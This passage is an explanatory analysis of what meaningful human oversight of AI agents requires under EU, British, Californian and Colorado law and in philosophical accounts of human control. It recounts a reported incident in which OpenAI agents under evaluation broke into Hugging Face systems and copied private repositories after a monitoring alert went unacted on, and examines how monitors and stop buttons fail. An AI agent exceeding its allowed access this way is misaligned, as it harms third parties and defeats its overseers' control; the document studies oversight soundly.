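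An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions. When the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed it, critics predicted that businesses would avoid the rules by adding a minimal human role, as they said businesses had done under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules. Some businesses asked the agency to accept a reviewer who was equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate but did not have to review each result. The agency refused, but it confirmed that a reviewer need not analyse every piece of information that exists.

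In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a version that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Its definition of human review is the most detailed of those discussed here. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), "meaningful human review" means review by a designated individual with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, be trained in this kind of review, and understand the system's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. The definition also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output".

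| | European guidelines on Article 22 | ICO draft guidance | California privacy rules | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she must know | Enough to be competent to change the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output | How to conduct the review; the system's use, limitations, inputs and main factors |
| What she must consider | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors | The output and other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence |
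| What power she needs | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it | Authority to approve, modify or override it |
| How she must treat the output | No routine application without real influence on the result | No token gestures | She must analyse it | She must not default to it |
| When she reviews | While the company is making the decision | Before the company applies the decision, every time | While the business is making the decision | After a bad outcome, if the person asks |
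| What her review achieves | Takes the decision outside Article 22 | Takes the decision outside Articles 22A to 22D | Takes the system outside the automated-decision rules | Fulfils a duty, but does not exempt the system |
| Time per decision, or limit on volume | None | None | None | None |

Colorado's law differs from the others on timing and effect. It covers a system, regardless of the quality of the human reviewer, whenever the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending.

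Suppose a bank's software scores loan applicants, and a loan officer reads each score together with the applicant's file. She understands how the score works, has the authority to lend to anyone, and sometimes lends to people with poor scores. In California, she counts as a human involved in the decision, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply to the software. Colorado's rules would apply, because she uses the score and it changes some decisions from yes to no. The bank would have to tell applicants that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain the software's role. It would also have to offer a human review of the refusal "to the extent commercially reasonable".

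The bank could argue that the score did not affect the outcome for a particular applicant because its reviewer would have refused them anyway. That argument might work for an applicant with no income and three recent defaults, but it would be hard to show across a whole portfolio. The attorney general may issue rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions and examples, and must by 1 January 2027 adopt rules on human review and on the notices that follow a bad outcome.

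The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens during a decision, from human intervention, which happens afterwards when somebody asks for it. Colorado's demanding definition belongs with intervention. This division of labour is sensible, because a reviewer who sees only disputed refusals will have far fewer cases than one who must review every decision, and she can reasonably spend half an hour on each. But people who don't know they have a good case, or don't have the energy to pursue it, never reach her.

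California's Senate Bill 947, a 2026 bill on automated systems at work, instead requires an employer to corroborate the system's output or not use it. This shifts the focus from the reviewer to the evidence. If software indicates that a warehouse worker has been skipping shifts, someone has to confirm it with a rota or a supervisor. An outsider can inspect that evidence later more easily than a reviewer's state of mind. But corroboration only helps if the second source is independent of the first. A clerk who had checked Pozo's number against Stellar's own records would have found the same wrong number.

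### Nobody says how long a review takes

These definitions cover only the reviewer, her powers and her material. They set no minimum time for each decision and no maximum number of decisions a day. A company could therefore hire a qualified person, give her training, full access and authority, and then send her so many cases that she has no time to use them. The manager in the ICO's red, amber and green example was already partly in this position.

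Critics raised this objection with the California agency while it was finishing its rules. They argued that preventing automation bias requires, among other things, reasonable guidelines on how many tasks a reviewer has to complete. They proposed that the definition require reviewers to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined, saying that the regulation already requires a reviewer to analyse the output, which includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". It called the definition a performance-based standard, so the test is whether the reviewer did the analysis.

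The reply is good as far as it goes. A reviewer who did not have time to analyse an output did not analyse it, so the business is in breach without a separate rule about time. A fixed minimum would also be hard to choose, because twenty seconds may be plenty for a meeting request and far too little for a mortgage. A company given a minimum of one minute could disable the approve button for 60 seconds while the employee ignored the output. The critics' own wording did not include a number either.

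The reply appears in a 141-page table of responses to comments, and a manager who reads only the regulation will not find the word "time" in the definition. Courts may give weight to the agency's explanation, but they don't have to treat it as part of the regulation. The ICO's draft guidance has the same gap. Its closest thing to a limit on volume is the rule that every decision needs a proper review. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

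A standard that sets no number can still limit how many reviews one person can do. If a proper review takes three minutes on average, one person can do 160 in an eight-hour day without a break. A company that logs 1,200 reviews a day by one person would have to explain how, whatever she was thinking as she did them. The FCC's staff could disregard volume when the only test was a click, but under a substantive test it is some of the best evidence.

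The objection shows that the test is much less predictable than its supporters suggest, though not that it is meaningless. A regulator can identify the clear failures from a staffing chart, and everyone would accept a reviewer who spends half an hour on one contested loan. Between those extremes, a company will learn whether a 90-second review was enough only when somebody sues.

### The verdict on the office agent

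On this view the employee does not supervise the office agent, or at least not all of its work. Part of the problem is that her buttons only let her approve a proposal, leave it waiting or stop the agent altogether. She cannot correct the amount on an invoice or turn a job applicant's rejection into an interview. Blocking a wrong payment changes the outcome in a way that matters, but blocking a rejection does little for the applicant, who still has no interview. The company could fix this part of the problem cheaply by adding an "edit" button.

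It can't fix the 24 seconds as easily. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she can read roughly 100 words before she has to click. That may be enough time to check a train booking against a calendar entry, but it is too short to compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note, and far too short to read an applicant's CV.

Supervision therefore has to be judged separately for each action. Suppose she takes 10 seconds over each of 1,100 routine proposals, which leaves just under three minutes for each of the other 100. She might supervise all 1,200 if 10 seconds is enough to see whether a routine booking is right, but she supervises none if she clicks without reading. Her colleague who studies the 100 riskiest proposals has supervised 100, the same number as on the formal view.

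The legal results for the job applicant whom the agent turns down after a reviewer's 24-second look differ by jurisdiction. In the EU, the rejection is probably a solely automated decision, so the company needs one of Article 22's three exceptions. In Britain, the company may go ahead without an exception but must provide the safeguards. In California, it would owe the applicant notice, access to information about the system and, in many cases, the chance to opt out. It would owe none of these if the reviewer had analysed the application properly. In Colorado, the law would cover the system because of the agent's recommendation, however carefully the reviewer read the application.

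Most of her 1,200 actions are not decisions about people, so these laws don't cover them. SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful", and a California court interpreting the word might borrow the definition of human involvement in the state's privacy rules. Under that definition, the employee's clicks would not be meaningful if she had no time to analyse what she was approving. The fit is imperfect, because the privacy rules concern a single decision about a consumer, while a cyberattack might consist of thousands of steps that each look harmless.

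The ICO has begun to consider agents specifically. In October 2026 it opened a call for evidence and said it expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). It mentioned human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach. For the office agent, that would mean sending the employee the job rejections and large payments and letting most bookings go through without her. She would then have time to judge what she approves, but the company would have to admit that nobody approves the rest.

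## The view that the power to watch and stop is enough

On the third view, a person supervises an AI system if she can see what it is doing and stop it in time, even if she approves nothing beforehand. Supporters think this arrangement, called a human on the loop, is often a better safeguard than a human in the loop who clicks to approve actions all day.

They argue that companies use agents to save people work, and that having someone approve every step brings much of that work back. The employee in the office example spends her whole day reviewing proposals that are right 99% of the time.

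The other part is how she divides her attention. If she splits her eight hours evenly among the agent's actions, a calendar invitation gets the same 24 seconds as the largest payment of the day. If a signal identified the 12 wrong actions, she could ignore the rest and spend 40 minutes on each. Without that signal, she would have to read everything, which takes as long after the agent acts as before.

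### What Article 14 requires

The strongest legal support for this view comes from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, sets out what the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
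- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

This list doesn't require the overseer to approve each action. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports the same reading. It refers to helping the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", which would be an odd phrase if she had to intervene every time.

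The drafters did require prior approval in one case. Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. They may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator. The software can still scan thousands of faces without anyone's approval.

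The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of this technology, so governments could remove much of the protection.

Article 14 still requires more than a stop button. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a provider of a highly autonomous and dangerous system might have to build in approvals as well. The power to reverse an output also goes further than the power to halt the system, since halting an agent after it has paid the wrong supplier does not recover the money. Halting in a "safe state" could also be difficult for an office agent. If an employee presses "stop" after the agent has cancelled a colleague's old flight but before it has booked the new one,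 the colleague has no flight.

On the other hand, Article 14 is mainly about what the design makes possible. It requires that the overseer be able to detect anomalies, and an overseer who has that ability may still spend the afternoon looking at something else. (Article 26 separately requires the company using the system to give the job to competent people.)

None of this binds providers yet. The postponed high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents, and that the technical standard covering human oversight was still a working draft. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Until they do, companies have no official figure for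 how quickly a person must be able to stop an agent.

American weapons policy leaves similar room. The Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this does not mean a human in the loop. The department's directive recognises weapons that select and engage targets by themselves while an operator can override them. However, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

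### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own customers, provides some of the best evidence on how people actually supervise agents. It uses two sets of data. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could not link these calls into longer sequences.

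By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can turn on auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

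The customers' own agents showed a similar pattern. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more independence, may also set harder tasks.

On this basis, Anthropic recommends that lawmakers focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively, which is almost exactly the third view. It argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

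The data are good evidence that many people stop approving each action once they are used to an agent, but much weaker evidence that watching is as safe as approving. This is because the study did not compare how many mistakes users caught with each method.

The reasons people interrupt Claude also don't settle whether the power to stop it is enough supervision. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves. A few interruptions may have prevented serious harm, but most seem like ordinary collaboration.

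It is also unclear whether the people who auto-approve are the people who interrupt, because both figures are averages across users with a given amount of experience. Both averages could rise if half of the experienced users switched on auto-approve and stopped watching while the other half became better at spotting mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

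The length of a turn matters too. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users had little to watch. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. It is much harder to pay attention to a program that is probably doing fine for 45 minutes than for 45 seconds.

One possible answer is that the agent can tell the person when to look. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. That helps when the agent is unsure but not when it is confidently wrong, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

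Anthropic lists several further limits. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its strongest findings come from one product that people mostly use for programming. Programmers can test code before they release it, whereas checking a legal document may take as much expertise as writing it. Claude classified the tool calls, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The true share of tool calls with a human in the loop is therefore probably lower than the reported 73%.

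Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells the agent and a law requiring approval of every action would make the agent less attractive. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, which come from private customer sessions. These are reasons to want independent evidence before writing the recommendation into law. They don't justify dismissing what the study reports about users' habits, and a company trying only to flatter its product might have left out the limitations.

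### How much time the watcher has

The power to stop a system protects people only if somebody can use it before the damage is permanent. The view therefore depends on a condition about time. Let *N* be the time a person takes to notice that an action is wrong, *D* the time she takes to decide what to do, and *H* the time she needs to halt the agent and reverse the action. Let *U* be the time from the action until its effect can no longer be undone. She is in a position to supervise that action only if

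*N* + *D* + *H* < *U*.

Suppose the company removes the "approve" button. The agent now acts by itself, still once every 24 seconds, and the employee checks its log once an hour. If the agent makes a mistake just after a check, she won't notice it for 60 minutes. If she then needs five minutes to decide and one minute to halt the agent and cancel the action, the left-hand side is 66 minutes in the worst case.

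Whether that is quick enough depends on the action. If the agent books a hotel at six in the evening with 24 hours' free cancellation, and she doesn't see the booking until nine the next morning, she still has nine hours to cancel it. A payment can leave her less time. If the company's bank sends all payments at five o'clock, she will catch a mistaken one entered at eleven in the morning but may miss one entered at half past four.

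An email to a customer cannot be unsent, so *U* is practically zero. If 300 of the day's 1,200 actions are emails, and mistakes are as common among them as among the other actions, three wrong emails will go out each day however closely she watches, because her stop button can only prevent later ones.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, but that figure is a poor guide to an office that mostly writes to people. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, while a large part of the office agent's job is emailing customers, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action. At a rate of 0.8%, the agent would take about ten irreversible actions a day, and the employee could easily approve those herself, but the actual number is probably higher.

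The company can also make *U* longer. If it holds every email in an outbox for two hours, her 66 minutes are enough. Customers get slower replies, but nobody has to click 300 times. Limits set in advance, such as a ceiling on payments, would reduce the harm from mistakes she misses. The company could keep a checkpoint for the few actions that nobody can undo or delay.

The hourly check gives her less time than it seems to, however. The log grows by 150 entries an hour, so if she reads them all, she has 24 seconds for each and saves no time. She saves time only by skipping entries, which is safe only if she can tell from the log which ones need review. Some mistakes leave no sign there. The entry for rejecting a good job applicant looks the same as the entry for rejecting a bad one. If she never notices the mistake, *N* has no upper limit and the condition fails however large *U* is.

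Removing the approvals also speeds up Stellar's calls, because they no longer wait for clicks. At three seconds each, the agent could now finish all 1,200 actions in an hour. Suppose it starts using an out-of-date list of bank accounts and she takes 66 minutes to stop it. At the old pace it would take 165 more actions in that time, but at the new pace it would finish the whole day's work.

So she supervises the hotel bookings, most of the payments and, if the company adds a delay, the emails. This doesn't improve the rejected applicant's legal position, because European and British regulators would still treat the decision as solely automated, however closely somebody watched the whole system.

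### Who could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had a monitoring tool and the power to halt its agents during the internal evaluation that led to the attack of July 2026, so on paper it met the third view's requirements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activities leading up to the breach began in May, and the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

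OpenAI had at least two earlier chances to stop the agents. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged their activity on 27 June, but the run continued. On 4 July, an internal service that the agents had compromised failed, and OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises the company's own timeline. The victim therefore ended the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July OpenAI found the agents' activity in its own systems and began revoking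 credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

For the people at OpenAI, then, *N* was about nine days, counting from 11 July. *U* was far shorter. According to Willison, the agents gained administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories, and nobody can undo that copying. Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI but still lost data.

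Counting from the alert on 27 June, however, OpenAI had two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. That was enough time to decide whether to stop them and to do so, and the events of 4 July suggest that OpenAI could interrupt the evaluation when it wanted to. Either nobody acted on the alert or somebody thought it safe to continue. Enough time is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since the person who can stop the agents must also recognise a reason to do so. A legal test that required only a monitor and an off switch would have counted these agents as supervised.

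A defender of the third view could reply that OpenAI simply watched badly. OpenAI's own account partly supports this. According to a heading in its technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But this is OpenAI's judgement of its own software after the event, and detection would only have shortened *N*. A tool did detect something on 27 June, and the agents carried on.

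Fortune reports that OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring, including by looking more closely at its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions. OpenAI also plans to centralise its incident response, which should make it less likely that an alert fails to lead to a halt, as happened in June.

The events of early July could both help and hurt OpenAI in California's lawsuit over the attack. They are some of the best evidence that OpenAI was overseeing its agents and could intervene, but they also show that it restarted the evaluations the day before the attack began.

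## The view that control means answering to human reasons and to a responsible person

On this view, a system is under human control if it would act differently when the relevant human reasons were different, and if at least one person understands the system and can properly answer for what it does. That person may have done most of their work before the system started. Watching a system is different from controlling it, so on this view it is unsurprising that OpenAI's monitor and off switch did not keep its agents out of Hugging Face.

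Supporters call this standard meaningful human control. Campaigners and diplomats argued about it in connection with weapons before philosophers extended it to cars and office software.

### From weapons to a general standard

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement after launch. States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty.

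The group's principle was that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force, and should therefore be morally responsible for them. Most people in the debate could agree, partly because the principle left open what control required. Liu and Xu write that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

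At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted them to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year, but they did not agree to negotiate one. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure.

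Legislators will therefore find no settled definition of "meaningful" in the law of weapons. The most useful definition comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set out two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people have the control that responsibility requires if the process that leads to their action responds to reasons and is their own. Suppose a woman with a severe fear of open spaces sees someone in the street who needs help. She knows she ought to go out but cannot make herself do it. Although her own mind keeps her indoors, the process doesn't respond to the reason she recognises for going out.

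Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine and the people around it as a single decision-making system. To meet their tracking condition, the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software stands between a person and the effect.

To explain "respond", they borrow from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you watch Roger Federer win a Wimbledon final on television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Rain has actually stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which he also won. He then wins this year's match. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick would say that you didn't know he had won, because your belief did not track the result.

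For a machine, tracking a reason for an action means that two statements about possible situations are true:

- if the reason were present, the system would take the action
- if the reason were absent, the system would not take it.

A weapon must also track the facts that bear on its commander's reasons. If children were at the target, it would have to detect them and hold fire because its commander has reason to spare them.

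A system can get the right answers without tracking the features that matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so the software relied on the background. It sorted new pictures correctly but would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The office agent could be right 99% of the time in the same way. Suppose that one day it proposes all 1,200 possible actions, and a careful person would refuse 12 of them because they are payments for goods that never arrived. The agent is wrong only 1% of the time, yet its behaviour doesn't depend at all on whether the goods arrived. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless somebody knows what the agent does when it ought to refuse.

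Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that probabilistic software can satisfy the condition, and that somebody may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

### Tracing

Tracing requires that at least one person who helped to design, program, operate or deploy the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

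The name comes from how philosophers explain a drunk driver's guilt. He may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with several people and a machine. An employee who could do nothing when a mistake happened may still be responsible for an earlier decision, and so may an engineer who never met her.

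One person has to meet both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Together, the two groups have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no one person has both, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one intends to misuse it.

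A company could satisfy the words "in a position to understand" too easily, since they arguably cover an employee with an unread manual in her drawer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect more of commanders, who they say should have a sound understanding of the weapon's limits. They also write that a legal duty to take responsibility is not enough if the commander doesn't regard the weapon's actions as her own. A court that adopted the test would have to choose between the definition and this stricter application. The stricter one fits the purpose better, since they want tracing to provide somebody who will act to prevent harm as well as somebody to blame afterwards.

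### Which reasons the system must follow

People have many reasons for wanting a machine to do something, and a machine can follow some of them but not others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange these reasons by how closely they bear on the machine's behaviour. A proximal reason is close to a single action, such as a driver's intention to steer right. A distal reason is further away and more complex, such as her plan to get home safely. The norms and values of a society are more distant than individual plans, and they affect the car through traffic law. So a government and the car's designers can also share in its control.

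They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry. The car responded to all the driver's proximal intentions. If he had braked, it would have slowed down. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car's behaviour didn't depend on that intention. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and it could not detect that the driver was unable to take over. A car that tracked his plan might have gradually slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

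This is a serious problem for the view that the power to stop is enough. The office agent stops whenever the employee presses "stop", just as the Tesla would have braked, which is the most proximal kind of tracking. The attack on Hugging Face is similar. The agents did what OpenAI was testing them on, but the people who designed the test presumably also wanted them to leave other companies alone, and the agents' behaviour does not seem to have depended on that.

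The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the reasons must be normative. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts for or against an action, whereas a motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act. The employee's wish to empty her queue before five o'clock is a motivating reason to approve an invoice. If the goods never arrived, she has a normative reason not to pay it, whether or not she has noticed. An agent that helped her finish by five would be responsive to her, but not in the way control requires.

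Veluwenkamp's argument creates a difficulty because some normative reasons apply to everybody. If paying a false invoice is wrong only because fraud makes the world worse, then the employee, her manager and the AI agent's developer all have the same reason to prevent it. A court that found that the agent responded to that reason would still not know who controlled it.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. A finance manager's role gives her a reason to guard her company's money that a passer-by does not have. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits their theory to cases where somebody has such a role. Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the idea that tracking identifies the responsible person and to use tracing for that instead. His solution looks easier for a court to apply. The court could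 ask whether the system responds to the right considerations and, separately, who is responsible for it, without deciding whether any reason belongs to one person alone.

### Setting an agenda before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents. In their main example, the head of a research group uses an agent to manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, declining unimportant requests and passing on whatever needs her attention.

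Even if she had time to review every item properly, she could still miss the problem. Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an existing appointment. Most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group considers supervising students one of her most important duties and would be dismayed by this pattern, but she could not see it in any single refusal. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a decent reason each time, and end up circulating it far more widely than her confidentiality rules allow.

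Periodic reviews would reveal patterns like these, but perhaps only after the harm, and a reviewer needs some standard to judge them by. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge, whom they call the principal, to set that standard beforehand in what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the research group might look like this:

- purposes: keep the week's correspondence moving, and give supervision priority over publicity
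- limits on what the agent may do: never send unpublished work outside the group
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle: students depend on the group leader in a way that journalists do not
- triggers for handing a decision back to a person: ask before refusing the same student twice.

Since nobody could write a complete agenda, they expect the principal to write down what she can, watch how it works out and revise it. Much of the agenda will come from her roles. For example, her university already has a confidentiality policy, and as a supervisor she has commitments to her students.

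The work then goes through three phases. In the specification phase, the principal writes the agenda and perhaps tests it on simulated messages. In the action phase, the agent works within the agenda, and a trigger may bring her back in. In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises it for the next round. If she finds that students have been losing out, she learns that she had a priority she never wrote down.

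Baum and colleagues take this pattern partly from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. They think monitoring is the part that works worst with agents, so they put most of the human effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. They call this anticipatory oversight, and it is a version of what engineers call a human over the loop. Baum and colleagues present it as a complement to live review, which the triggers are meant to start.

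A written agenda has no effect if the agent ignores it, so training has to make the agent responsive to it, and restrictions inside and around the software have to stop the agent when training fails. Baum and colleagues also require that the agenda keep its reasons and exceptions rather than be reduced to a list of rules. The principal must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, and her revisions must reach the agent. A system would fail their test if nobody could read its justifications, however many it produced.

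### Four ways to fail, and who has to answer

Baum and colleagues identify four points where the link between the principal's reasons and the agent's behaviour can break. The examples here extend their research group case.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal leaves out something that her role required | The agenda doesn't mention students | The principal |
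| Translation | The software cannot turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | "Give priority to students" becomes "accept students if the slot is free" | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda while it works | It sends out a manuscript despite the limit | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the record against the agenda, or the software keeps no readable record | The pattern of refusals continues all term | The principal, or the provider if the record is at fault |

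The table helps a court distinguish mistakes that look the same from outside. A student who cannot get a meeting suffers the same loss in every row, but the evidence and the defendant differ.

An agent can do harm even when nothing in the table has gone wrong. For example, a confidential draft might leak in a way that nobody could have foreseen, even though the principal wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the results carefully. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the leak, because guarding against leaks was part of her role. They call this strict moral answerability, following earlier work by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. "Strict" means that it doesn't depend on fault.

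Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people the agenda was meant to protect. The principal can justify what happened by showing that the agent's conduct was right. She can offer an excuse by admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have known about it. She can also argue that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. The question of blame arises only if she has no justification or excuse.

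David Shoemaker, another philosopher, objects that nobody can answer for a harm that she had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that although the principal had no chance to stop this particular leak, she could have taken precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks. This reply works for someone who chose to use the agent and could set its terms, but much less well for an employee whose manager gives her the agent, the settings and the queue.

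More than one person can be fully answerable for the same harm. If the principal's agenda was reasonable and the software failed to follow it, she and the provider both owe an explanation, and neither one's obligation reduces the other's. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation, so strict answerability is a modest burden, since explaining is easier than paying damages. Even so, courts have already applied something like it. Uber lost in Amsterdam largely because it could not explain what its employees had contributed to the decisions about drivers.

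### How an agent that nobody watches can be under control

Two hypothetical companies use the same office agent. At one, the finance manager has written rules for when the agent may pay an invoice. She tested it on old invoices, including some known frauds, and found that it held back the bad ones. It stops and asks her whenever a supplier's bank details change, but otherwise nobody approves payments as they happen. Every Friday she checks the week's payments for patterns she doesn't like and adjusts the agent's instructions. She knows that the directors will come to her if money goes missing.

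The other company left the agent on its default settings and hired an employee to approve its 1,200 daily proposals. She approves them all without reading them. Nobody at the company could explain why the agent pays one invoice and holds another.

On this view, the agent that nobody watches may be under meaningful human control, while the one with 1,200 human approvals a day is not. The system that must respond to reasons includes the employee. If an invoice were false, the agent would propose to pay it and she would approve it, so the system doesn't track whether invoices are false. Tracing fails as well. The employee knows that she will be held to account, but she doesn't understand the agent. The provider's engineers understand it but assume that their customers will answer for its use, so understanding and accountability are split as they are between the programmers and the commanders.

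The clicks do no harm in themselves, and an employee who read the riskiest proposals would improve tracking at either company. But on this view, human approval matters only for what it contributes to the system's responses and to somebody's understanding.

Writers on weapons disagree in the same way. Some insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues instead that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, even when nobody is involved in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control in advance and from far away. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring a general to assess a weapon doesn't ensure that she can. She would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war,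 its resistance to tampering and whether her staff could switch it off immediately.

Several of the laws on supervision fit poorly with this result. If the agent also rejected job applicants, the finance manager's work would not help her company under European or British data-protection law, because nobody would have looked at the individual applications. SB 53 may fit better, if "oversight" covers work like hers.

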